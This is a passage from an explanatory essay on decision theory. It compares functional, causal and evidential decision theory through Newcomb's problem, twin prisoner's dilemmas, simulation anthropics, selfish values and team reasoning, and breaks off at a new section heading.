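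Fusco reports that James Joyce gives a different answer. If the theory is true, he argues, the agent isn't really facing a decision, because one of her options is impossible, although she doesn't know which. She should therefore consider only what would happen if the theory were false. For software twins, this suggests that she should consider only the possibility that the match isn't guaranteed, in which case CDT recommends defecting. But if she is completely certain of the match, Joyce's approach gives her no possibilities to consider.

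*Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes a rule that may treat perfect twins differently from imperfect ones. An agent should keep fixed whatever her decision doesn't affect, but should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is possible together with those fixed facts. For software twins, this seems to favour cooperating, because the agent can cooperate only if her twin does too. If the twin could choose differently, and nothing else ruled out a mismatch, both of the agent's options would be possible whatever the twin chose. CDT's usual reasoning would then apply, and she should defect. If this is the right way to apply the rule, even a tiny chance of a mismatch could make it favour defecting, while EDT would still recommend cooperating.

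## The agent as an algorithm

Defenders of FDT think that an agent who asks what would happen if she cooperated should imagine a change in the program that she and her twin both run, not a fault in her own computer. They apply this idea to people as well as software, so they need to say what an agent's program is and what else changes when its output changes.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a way of deciding as a mathematical function. Just as addition takes 6288 and 1048 and returns 7336, a decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent's brain computes this function, and other things, such as her twin's brain, may compute it too.

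Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, we can be nearly sure that the other will show the same for that sum. Neither affects the other, and they may have different designs, but they compute the same function.

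Two calculators don't need a common history to agree. Calculators on Earth probably have one, but aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would agree with ours too. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down the Paris calculator's output would write something different if the output were different.

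FDT grew out of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky set out in 2010. Under that theory, too, agents should choose as if they were determining the output of the computation they carry out. Demski understands "FDT" as an umbrella term for several theories of this kind and says it is vague partly by design.

### The formula

CDT and FDT can both use an operation called "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent draws a graph of her situation, with arrows from each thing to whatever depends on it. To evaluate an option, she sets one point in the graph to a value and follows the arrows leading away from it to see what changes. Everything else stays as it was. Under CDT, she sets her act:

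U(A) = Σ P(S | do(act = A)) × u(A & S)

Under FDT, she sets the output of her decision function:

F(A) = Σ P(S | do(output = A)) × u(A & S)

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) gives both formulas in this form and sums up FDT as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The agent's graph has to include the result of a calculation she hasn't finished. This isn't circular, because she only needs a label for the result, just as someone can write "let x be the sum" before adding.

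In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the graph for CDT starts with whatever made the players alike. Arrows lead from there to the agent's choice and to her twin's, and from both choices to her winnings. The only arrow from her own choice goes to her winnings, so setting that choice to "cooperate" doesn't change how likely her twin is to cooperate.

The graph for FDT starts with the output of the function that both players compute, and arrows lead from it to both players' choices. If the agent sets the output to "cooperate", her twin cooperates as well. The table also includes a version in which the twin's computer has a 1% chance of doing the opposite of what its program returns. As before, q is the agent's credence that her twin cooperates.

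| | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| FDT, if the twin's computer never fails | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT, if it fails 1% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 |

### A predictor and a lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the agent in Newcomb's problem in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind, because the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides. The output of her function so has one arrow to her act and another to the forecast, which determines what is in the opaque box. If she sets the output to "one-box", the box has a 99% chance of being full, and one-boxing is worth an expected $990,000. If she sets it to "two-box", the box has a 1% chance of being full, and two-boxing is worth an expected $11,000.

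Under FDT, being confident that the box is full gives the agent no reason to take both boxes, just as seeing the million gave her none in the transparent version. When she supposes that her algorithm had a different output, she also supposes that the predictor's forecast was different.

Yudkowsky and Soares also use the calculators against the dominance argument for two-boxing. They say that changing the act while keeping the forecast fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this misdescribes CDT. When a follower of CDT considers one-boxing, she can suppose that her decision function returns "one-box" and that the predictor made a mistake, which is possible if the predictor is sometimes wrong.

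The graph for CDT has the same shape in the smoking lesion problem as in Newcomb's problem, but the graph for FDT doesn't. In FDT's graph for the smoking lesion problem, the output of the agent's function has an arrow to her act but none to the cancer, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning. Her chance of cancer is the same whichever output she supposes, so she should smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the lesion influences her act by changing her desires, which are inputs to her function. People with the lesion calculate what to do if they enjoy smoking, and people without it calculate what to do if they slightly dislike smoking. Supposing that the first calculation returns "smoke" doesn't give anyone the lesion. Since the agent can't tell which calculation she is doing, smoking is better by $1,000 times the probability that she has the lesion.

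### Whether this explains why followers of FDT do well

Yudkowsky and Soares think followers of EDT lose money because they take too many correlations into account, and followers of CDT because they take too few. On this view, followers of FDT do better because they consider their correlations with predictors and twins but not with lesions.

Levinstein and Soares offer a new case against CDT, called Death on Olympus. It adds a third option to Death in Damascus, and Death is now a perfect predictor. The agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her, for a net gain of $500.

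| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities dominate Olympus, so CDT rules out climbing. An agent who follows CDT dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. Under FDT, Death's forecast changes with the output of the agent's function, so each city is worth $0, Olympus is worth $500, and the agent climbs.

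Followers of EDT also climb. Levinstein and Soares say that EDT gives the right answer for the wrong reason, but the winnings can't support that claim, because followers of both theories get $500.

Defenders of CDT already accept that it is profitable to be a one-boxer before the forecast, so explaining why followers of FDT get rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't require subjunctive dependence. FDT's defenders need subjunctive dependence to explain why an agent should still one-box after the predictor has left.

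Murder Lesion, a case Levinstein and Soares take from Joyce, is a harder test. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10 units of utility, missing him −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. So out of 100 people, 16 shoot and miss, and 8 shoot and hit. Those who shoot get an average of (16 × −30 + 8 × 10) ÷ 24, or about −16.7.

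Levinstein and Soares fill in the details by supposing that some people shoot or hold back automatically and the rest do what FDT recommends. FDT then recommends shooting, because the output of the agent's function doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, and a 20% chance of −30 with an 80% chance of 10 gives an expected value of 2. They accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but they attribute this to factors that FDT can't affect.

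Two-boxers say much the same about the empty box. Defenders of FDT can answer that the box's contents depend on the output of the agent's function, whereas the lesion doesn't. But that answer uses subjunctive dependence to decide which losses to excuse, so they can't also treat FDT agents' winnings as independent evidence that subjunctive dependence is what matters.

Schwarz describes a case in which followers of FDT seem to do worse because they take subjunctive dependence into account. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, while a follower of CDT in his position has none and is happier.

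A reader objected that the story is contradictory if the son's choice is certain to match his father's. Schwarz replied that he only meant the match to be likely. A better defence might be that father and son probably had different beliefs and desires, so they weren't doing the same calculation. But that defence would make it harder to treat imperfect twins as twins.

### A predictor who goes by nationality

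In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill points out that someone can predict choices without modelling anyone's reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box, and the predictor only checks the agent's nationality. Or perhaps the predictor has painted the transparent box green because it knows that the agent loves green and will struggle to leave the box behind. Neither predictor runs anything like the agent's decision function, so it seems the agent should two-box under FDT. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting are like this. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though its defenders cite the appeal of one-boxing as a reason to accept it.

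Defenders of FDT can accept this. Levinstein and Soares say that a follower of FDT should two-box if she knows that the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. This concedes less than it seems to, because EDT also recommends two-boxing if the agent already knows her own eye colour or nationality, as in Wells's Bluecomb. The two theories disagree only if she doesn't know what the predictor found.

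But the concession weakens the argument from riches. One-boxers are richer on average even when the predictor bases its forecast on nationality, so defenders of FDT can't rely on average winnings alone in the original problem either. They have to add that the forecast depends on the agent's decision function.

It isn't always clear when a forecast depends on the agent's decision function. Levinstein and Soares also imagine that Death just looks up the agent's location in an appointment book. They say that if the book is reliable, its contents depend on her decision function, however Death uses the book. Taken literally, this would also apply to a list of people's nationalities, if nationality were a reliable enough guide to their choices. The natural way to separate the two cases is to say that the appointment would have been different if she had decided differently, but her nationality wouldn't.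 That seems right, but we were supposed to use subjunctive dependence to work out what would have been different, and here we have to know that already to recognise the dependence.

Demski suggests that there could be some dependence even in the nationality case. Suppose the agent is one of the 10% of Scots who grew up with a fairy tale that influences how they choose. If she imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the rest of that 10% choosing differently too, though that might not be enough to change what the predictor expects of Scots.

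### From a lesion to a predictor by small steps

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a lesion and a predictor. He imagines a physical process, S, that makes people tend to one-box and also determines whether there is money in their boxes. FDT treats S like a lesion and recommends two-boxing. In a second case, someone looks at S and fills the boxes accordingly. MacAskill assumes that FDT's defenders will recommend one-boxing here, since someone is making a prediction. He thinks it arbitrary that adding a person should matter so much. He then imagines a long series of cases in which S gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

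Defenders of FDT don't have to accept his assumption about the person. Someone who only looks at S is like the predictor who only looks at eye colour, so the agent should two-box in both cases. The long series is harder for them to answer. Demski replies that a tiny change can switch the advice of any theory based on expected utility. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a small adjustment can reverse their order. CDT's advice can also switch if the agent becomes slightly more confident that one thing causes another.

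Whether this answers MacAskill depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Let δ be how much more likely the opaque box is to be full if the agent's function returns "one-box" than if it returns "two-box". Then

F(one-box) − F(two-box) = $1,000,000 × δ − $1,000

For a lesion, δ is 0 and two-boxing is $1,000 better. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time, δ is 0.98 and one-boxing is $979,000 better. If δ rises smoothly through the series, the advice switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when δ is 0.001. The switch is harmless because the two choices are worth the same at that point.

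But if two systems either compute the same function or don't, δ could jump from 0 to 0.98. Demski's reply wouldn't help then, because a tiny physical change would make a difference of $980,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor with an imperfect model still depends on the agent's function, but less strongly. That suggests that dependence comes in degrees, though they don't explain how to measure it.

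### The calculator with reversed signs

MacAskill also objects that there may be no fact about which algorithm a device runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If the sign means the same thing there, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours and only the notation is different. MacAskill thinks that nothing beyond our interpretation makes one description correct. He concludes that there is also no fact about whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm, so FDT doesn't settle what she should do.

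This particular example isn't much of a problem for FDT. Someone who knows how the signs work can predict either calculator's display from the other's, whatever the signs mean. Similarly, if the agent's program and her twin's are in programming languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters, she can translate one into the other without changing what it does, so she has no reason to stop treating her twin as a twin.

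MacAskill's more general worry is harder to answer. If we can match physical states to the steps of a calculation however we like, many physical processes run many different algorithms. He imagines that part of the US economy happens to match the agent's decision function. When she supposes that her function returns a different output, she would also have to suppose that the economy is different, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

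Demski agrees that an account of computation should avoid this result, and that finding such an account is a serious obstacle. But he thinks we need one because, if minds are computations, whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it. This argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that minds are computations. Another reply would be to allow only matches that we can describe without first working out what the agent will decide. That would allow swapping letters or signs, but not matching her reasoning to the economy state by state after both have run their course.

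### Supposing the impossible

If the twins' function returns "cooperate" for given inputs, it does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. But to evaluate defecting, a follower of FDT must ask what would happen if her function returned "defect" for those inputs. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason with counterpossibles, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

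Schwarz has three worries about it:

- When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows from it. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then on the supposition that it recommends two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, would contain a million dollars and would contain a round square.
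- If the agent stays certain of basic arithmetic, her credences under the supposition no longer obey the laws of probability, because arithmetic implies that the supposition is false.
- It is unclear how far the change should spread. If FDT gave different advice in this problem, it might also give different advice in others. The agent might then have to do something here because of the benefits of doing something else in another problem.

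Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may be impossible, such as that the twin prime conjecture is false. They add that followers of FDT only need to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how a forecast would change. But mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is false, whereas a follower of FDT who has worked out that she will one-box has to suppose something she knows is impossible.

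Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that this problem rarely arises for people, although he favours CDT. "My decision function" can refer to a particular function, or it can be a description that a different function could have fitted, just as "the tallest person in the room" could have described someone else. On the second reading, "my decision function returns 'two-box'" can be false without being impossible, because the agent could have had a different function. Kocurek thinks this reading suits people better, because they rarely know which function they use. Schwarz similarly asks why the agent shouldn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes.

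This works well in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been a different kind of person, the predictor would have examined that kind of person and probably made a different forecast. It works less well in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the agent had used a different function, her twin might still have used the old one, because nothing about her caused her twin to use it. To conclude that she should cooperate, she must also assume that her twin's function would have changed along with hers.

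Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar version of FDT, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used some other function. They reject it because she would also have to imagine that everyone who predicts her real function makes forecasts as if it behaved like the other one. She would again be supposing something impossible.

Kocurek accepts that the problem remains for agents who are certain which function they use. These might include a decision theorist who is sure she would follow FDT whatever it recommended, or an AI system with access to its own source code. He suggests that such an agent can treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. We can consider what would be true if "not" or "and" meant something different, and a theorist can describe such beliefs without breaking the laws of probability. This answers Schwarz's second worry, but it doesn't fully answer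 the others, because we still need to know which changes of meaning are reasonable. Kocurek says this depends on the context.

### Twins who are slightly different

Suppose one twin is in a red room and the other is in a blue one. They use the same decision function but with different inputs, so strictly speaking they are doing different calculations. If the agent sets the output of her own calculation but not her twin's, FDT recommends defecting, though it would be odd for the colour of a room to make that much difference.

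Defenders of FDT can avoid this result by appealing to symmetry. Suppose the colours play no part in the agent's reasoning. If we write down every step by which her function gets from her inputs to "cooperate", and then swap "red" and "blue" throughout, we get a correct calculation for her twin that also ends in "cooperate". The same swap works for a calculation that ends in "defect". So whichever output she supposes for herself, she can infer that her twin's would be the same. The argument fails if the colours matter, for example if red rooms make the twins more suspicious.

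A slight difference in code is more difficult, because there may be no simple way to translate one program into the other. Suppose the twin runs a later version of the agent's program, in which a programmer has changed how it estimates small risks. Both versions may return "cooperate". But to evaluate defecting, the agent needs to know whether the later version would return "defect" if hers did. Some critics think this question has no answer, because mathematics doesn't determine how one function would behave if another gave an output it can't give. These critics conclude that FDT gives no definite advice even in most versions of Newcomb's problem, since predictors don't usually run exact copies of people.

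Levinstein and Soares think that if a predictor uses a decent approximation of the agent, its output should still vary with hers. They admit they have no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough for this to hold.

The agent might not need one if she can estimate the probability s that her twin's program is similar enough. Suppose that otherwise her twin's choice doesn't depend on her function. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, cooperating is better by $1,000,000 × s − $1,000, so she should cooperate whenever s is above 0.001. With the textbook's prison sentences, if a partner who isn't similar enough is equally likely to confess or stay silent, she should stay silent whenever s is above one third. So she often doesn't need a precise estimate. But the critics will say that she has nothing to estimate if there is no fact about which programs are similar enough.

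She could instead ask how much she would learn about her twin's choice from learning her own. Levinstein and Soares suggest that an agent can learn something about subjunctive dependence from her conditional probabilities. Using these probabilities would give her advice about every near-copy, but EDT already uses them. If every correlation counts as subjunctive dependence, so does the one between smoking and the lesion, and FDT loses what distinguishes it from EDT. Counting only identical calculations would avoid this, but she would then get clear advice about exact copies and little else.

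Defenders of FDT sometimes reply that CDT has a similar problem, because its followers need to know what causes what. Demski traces this reply to Yudkowsky's work on timeless decision theory. But scientists can discover causes by experiment, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody has worked out an equivalent method for subjunctive dependence.

Demski isn't sure that causes are always easier to find. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to learn that it controls its copy than that the two run on separate computers. It would then treat its copy as FDT's defenders recommend, but only because the copy had always made the same choice. If a light had always come on when the robot cooperated, the robot would have the same evidence that it controlled the light, even if the match had been a coincidence.

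## Treating a copy as oneself: beliefs, options and values

If two programs are exact copies and get the same inputs, neither can tell which one it is. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), an essay that uses such twins to argue against CDT, concludes that each program is both copies. The thought that "my twin is me" makes cooperating look obvious, but it can mean several things. It might change the agent's beliefs about where she is, her options or her values. CDT takes an agent's credences, utilities and options as given, so we can change one of these without changing the theory and see what it recommends.

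### Beliefs: the agent may be the simulation

Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast by running a detailed simulation of the agent and seeing which boxes it takes. Carlsmith points out that the simulation mustn't be able to tell that it is a simulation. If it could, it might one-box to get the opaque box filled, and the real agent, knowing she was real, could then take both boxes and make the forecast wrong. So an agent facing such a predictor can't be sure she is the real one.

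*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains how this uncertainty can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing. Assume that the agent wants the real person to have as much money as possible, whether or not she is that person. Let s be her credence that she is the simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, and the real person gets $1,000,000 more. If she is real, one-boxing costs her $1,000.

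U(one-box) − U(two-box) = s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

One-boxing is better whenever her probability of being the simulation, s, is above 1/1001. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, it is better by $499,500 on average. Ordinary CDT gives this result because the simulation chooses before the predictor fills the box, and its choice helps to cause what goes into it.

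FDT recommends the same act for a different reason. Cooper and colleagues note that under theories like FDT, the agent's decision settles both her act and the forecast, whereas here she affects only one of them and doesn't know which. With a perfect predictor, the advantage of one-boxing under FDT is $999,000, twice as much as here.

If the predictor is less accurate, it is harder to say how confident she should be that she is the simulation. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent, and on heads it fills the box at random, so its forecasts are right 75% of the time. She chooses twice on tails and once on heads. The Sleeping Beauty puzzle has the same structure. Someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell one waking from another. "Halfers" think waking gives her no evidence about the coin, which here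 makes s one quarter. "Thirders" give equal credence to each of the three possible occasions for choosing, which makes s one third. One-boxing is better by $249,250 according to halfers and by about $332,667 according to thirders.

The dispute between thirders and halfers matters only if the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it simulates the agent with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, and so is right with probability (1 + t)/2. For thirders, s is t/(1 + t), and CDT recommends one-boxing when t is above 0.001, or accuracy is above 0.5005. EDT has exactly the same threshold. For halfers, s is t/2, and CDT's threshold is an accuracy of about 0.501. The thirders' agreement with EDT fits a result by Piccione and Rubinstein, which Cooper and colleagues build on. If everything that depends on the agent's choice does so through exact copies of her, CDT combined with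 thirder credences always permits the policy that looked best in advance.

None of this helps if the agent can rule out being the simulation. A critic of FDT, in the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so an agent who is conscious knows that she is real. The predictor could still be reliable, because an unconscious simulation could go through the same steps as the agent, including the step "I am conscious", and reach the same choice. Both would then take two boxes, the forecast would be right, and the opaque box would be empty. So whether CDT recommends one-boxing here can depend on whether the agent could be a simulation, which decision theory can't settle.

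### Why this doesn't help a selfish twin

The calculation assumed that the simulation cares about the real person's money. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, which also argues that followers of CDT should one-box, states this assumption and acknowledges that the argument may fail at this point. Carlsmith imagines a simulation that cares only about itself. The predictor will shut it down as soon as it has chosen, so the contents of the boxes don't matter to it. When both versions of the agent are selfish in this way, one-boxing gains her nothing if she is the simulation and costs her $1,000 if she is real. Two-boxing is then better by (1 − s) × $1,000, which is $500 when s is one half.

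A selfish agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma is in much the same position. Suppose one prisoner is in an east room and the other in a west room, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be either. How much she gains by cooperating depends on whose payoff she cares about.

| What she wants | Effect of cooperating if she is in the east room | Effect if she is in the west room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
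| Money for herself, whichever prisoner she is | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Money for the prisoner in the east room | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $499,500 |

The agent's beliefs are the same in both rows. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation has no winnings of its own, so it is natural to imagine it acting for the real person's benefit. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner has her own winnings, and being unsure which prisoner she is gives her no reason to cooperate unless she also wants money for a particular prisoner who may not be her.

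Cooper and colleagues extend their method to a twin by treating the twin as though she ran simulations of the agent. In their example, the agent, Dorothea, gets 3 units of utility if she and her twin Theodora both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Dorothea defects and 0 if only Dorothea cooperates. Theodora wakes twice and chooses each time, with no memory of the other waking, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her chance of cooperating on each waking rises nonlinearly with Dorothea's probability of cooperating, from one in six if Dorothea is certain to defect to five in six if Dorothea is certain to cooperate.

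Dorothea would face the same odds if Theodora ran three simulations of her on each waking and followed the majority five times out of six. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so the thirders' method gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. CDT then permits the best available policy, but it also permits two others. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which averages about 2.19. Dorothea can also always defect, which averages 2.08, or cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which averages about 1.68 and is the worst policy of all.

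It also requires every simulated Dorothea to care about the real one's prison sentence. And Theodora isn't running any simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, however it works. But a follower of CDT who believes she is one particular woman in one particular cell can reasonably ask for better evidence that she might be part of her sister's thinking. Even if we grant such beliefs, in some cases where the other party's behaviour changes abruptly as the agent's policy changes, no reasonable set of them makes CDT permit the best policy.

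Carlsmith thinks that CDT is wrong, and he objects to defending it by supposing that the agent might be the copy. If he wears a blue hat and his twin a red one, he knows which of them he is, but he still thinks he should cooperate if their choices are closely enough correlated. The defence also doesn't apply when a predictor relies on the agent's genes, because there is then no simulation that she could be.

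### Values: caring about the twin's money

An agent who regards her twin as herself may want her twin to be rich. With the usual payoffs, cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives her twin $1,000,000, whatever the twin does. Let w be the weight she gives to a dollar for her twin relative to a dollar for herself.

U(cooperate) − U(defect) = w × $1,000,000 − $1,000

Under CDT, she should cooperate whenever w is above one thousandth.

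| Weight on the twin's money | Advantage of cooperating under CDT |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.01 | $9,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

Very little concern is enough because the stakes are so lopsided. With the textbook's prison sentences, she needs to care a good deal more. If she is sure her partner will stay silent, she should stay silent too when she gives her partner's years more than one seventh the weight of her own. If she is sure her partner will confess, she should stay silent only if that weight is above three fifths.

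These figures don't depend on how similar the twin is to her. Someone who cared a hundredth as much about a stranger's money as about her own would cooperate with the stranger for the same reason, even if their choices were unrelated. By contrast, EDT and FDT recommend cooperating with a close enough copy when w is zero.

Carlsmith separates the two reasons with a variant in which the authorities alter the copy's values. The original wants to build utopias, the copy wants to make paperclips, and each knows which it is. Concern for what the copy wants gives the original no reason to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks the original should cooperate anyway if the choices are sufficiently correlated and mutual cooperation is good enough for it. Anyone who agrees must think that correlation matters in its own right. CDT rejects that claim, and redescribing cooperation as generosity towards oneself leaves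 it out.

### Whether an algorithm should care about algorithms

In the blog post that raised the point about consciousness, the critic also uses the idea of identity to object to FDT. The critic argues that if the agent is the algorithm in the predictor's simulation, a self-interested agent should care about that algorithm and not about the person in front of the real boxes. Such an agent would then have no reason to care which boxes the algorithm chose.

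This is a good objection if the simulation is selfish, and it is equivalent to Carlsmith's. It is less effective against someone who thinks the agent is the function that both the brain and the simulation compute. A function cannot own money, so if anything is good for it, that is most plausibly what happens to the people and machines that compute it. In Newcomb's problem, only the real person can get any money, so someone who wanted the function to prosper would want that person to find a full box.

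FDT's defenders can also deny that the beneficiary of a choice has to be the one who makes it. An executor makes choices for the benefit of heirs, and a utility function can give weight to anything. FDT's formula counts only the agent's own winnings, and the theory still recommends cooperating with a twin. A critic may find it odd to include copies in the self when choosing but exclude them when measuring welfare. That objection applies to the phrase "I am the algorithm", which isn't needed to calculate FDT's advice.

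### Selfish values under updateless theories

A more technical worry is that updateless theories can't represent a purely selfish agent. It comes up in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where two readers discuss whether a selfish agent who sees a bomb should avoid it, given that she might be a simulation. One of them explains that updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, assigns utilities to complete histories of the world. A selfish agent wants things to go well for herself, so she needs to assign utilities to histories that also mark one individual as "me", which philosophers call centred histories.

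Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied, and one of the two will then be asked either to take one unit of pleasure for herself or to give two units to the other. Beforehand, the agent has an equal chance of becoming the one who chooses or the other one. She therefore expects one unit from a policy of giving and half a unit from a policy of taking, so she would like to bind herself to give. But once she knows that she is the one choosing, giving gets her nothing and taking gets her one unit. An updateless theory that counts both copies' pleasure still recommends giving, and she may object that it replaces her selfish values with kindness to her copies.

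One repair the second reader suggests is for the agent to adopt a utility function that counts only copies in her exact situation, such as those who never bound themselves and now see a bomb. That function gives the selfish answer without a pointer. The first reader replies that the agent would then have different and rather alien values, since she would care about everyone who fits a description and not about herself as such. People might reasonably hesitate to change themselves in that way, and probably couldn't make the change last. The second reader also proposes that a selfish agent would, in simple cases, choose in advance to care about the sum of what all her possible selves want. That seems right for the agent who is about to be copied, but it doesn't show that the copy who has to give up her pleasure already wants that sum.

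*Where do selfish values come from?* describes a similar problem with designing a selfish agent. The designer could make the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions, let it acquire values as it learns about the world, or build in a fixed, detailed description of the agent to be favoured. Agents of the first two kinds would want to change themselves in some problems. An agent with a fixed description avoids this problem, but the design doesn't fit people, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

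An updateless theory can recommend cooperation to exact twins without specifying whose money counts, as long as the twins are certain to match. Suppose that both programs have a utility function that counts only the winnings of the machine in the east room. That machine gets $1,000,000 if their shared policy is to cooperate and $1,000 if it is to defect. The same is true of the machine in the west room, so counting its winnings instead, or adding the two together, gives the same ranking. The theory does have to specify whose money counts when a policy benefits one copy at the expense of the other.

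### Options: choosing for the pair

If the agent and her twin are a single chooser, the options are joint acts that specify what each prisoner does, rather than "cooperate" and "defect".

| Joint act | Agent's winnings | Twin's winnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Only the agent defects | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Only the twin defects | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
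| Both defect | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

A follower of CDT who could choose any of these joint acts, and cared only about her own money, would choose to defect while her twin cooperated. So enlarging her options isn't enough to produce mutual cooperation. We also have to give the pair a shared goal, such as the largest total payout, or remove the joint acts in which the prisoners differ. The stipulation that the twins are exact copies might justify removing those acts. CDT would then recommend that both cooperate, because the agent gets $999,000 more than if both defect.

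Another reader of Carlsmith's essay thinks we should identify the agent with the algorithm the copies share, rather than with any one copy, because the decision can settle which copies exist. In the reader's example, five rooms are numbered from 1 to 5, and a room contains a copy only if its number is within 1 of the whole number that the copies all write. If they write 3, rooms 2, 3 and 4 are occupied, and if they write 7, all five are empty. A follower of CDT can answer that a woman who finds herself in room 3 already exists. She may be confident that she won't write 7, but on this view writing it wouldn't empty any of the rooms.

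The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed team reasoning, an account of joint choice that doesn't depend on copies. A person who reasons this way asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She works out which combination of acts would be best for the group and does her part in it. In the prisoner's dilemma, two team reasoners who want the best total for the pair will both cooperate.

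Asking what the two players should do together is different from caring about the other player, as a coordination game called Hi-Lo shows. Two players each choose "high" or "low". Each gets $10 if both choose high, $1 if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. The players always receive the same amount, so caring about each other would not change which outcomes they prefer. A player who asks what she should do can conclude that high is better only if she thinks the other has more than a one in eleven chance of choosing it. If each expects the other to choose low, each has a good reason to choose low. A player who asks what the two of them should do sees immediately that both should choose high.

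Team reasoning also differs from the argument for cooperating with a twin. Two strangers with nothing in common can reason as a team if they both think of themselves as members of one, while exact copies may each ask "What should I do?" rather than "What should we do?" Bacharach holds that whether people see a situation as "ours" depends partly on their psychology, and Sugden stresses that a team member needs assurance that the others are reasoning in the same way. Neither condition follows from the fact that two prisoners will choose alike.

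### Which changes keep the original problem

Nozick's story doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecasts, so a simulation can be added without altering the boxes or the payoffs. A follower of CDT who thinks she may be the simulation can then one-box without changing her view of rational choice, provided that she cares about the real person's money. But two-boxers were defending the choice of someone who knows that the forecast is already made. If she is told that she isn't a simulation, or that the predictor relied on something else, CDT recommends two-boxing again, so the change in beliefs doesn't settle the disputed version of the problem.

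An agent who gives weight to her twin's money faces a different problem. If she values it as much as her own, cooperating is better by $999,000 whatever the twin does, so it dominates defecting, and EDT and CDT both recommend it. This new game may better describe how some people feel about their copies, but it can't show what someone should do if she wants money only for herself, as the original problem stipulates.

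Letting the pair choose also replaces the problem with a different one, because the agent no longer has to take another prisoner's choice into account. The change is harder to notice when the twins are exact copies, since the pair can only both cooperate or both defect, and each prisoner already expected one of those two outcomes. But the dominance argument for defecting concerns one prisoner, who controls one act. She can accept that a pair that controls both acts should cooperate and still ask what she should do when she controls only her own.

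## Whether a new conception of the agent changes the decision problem

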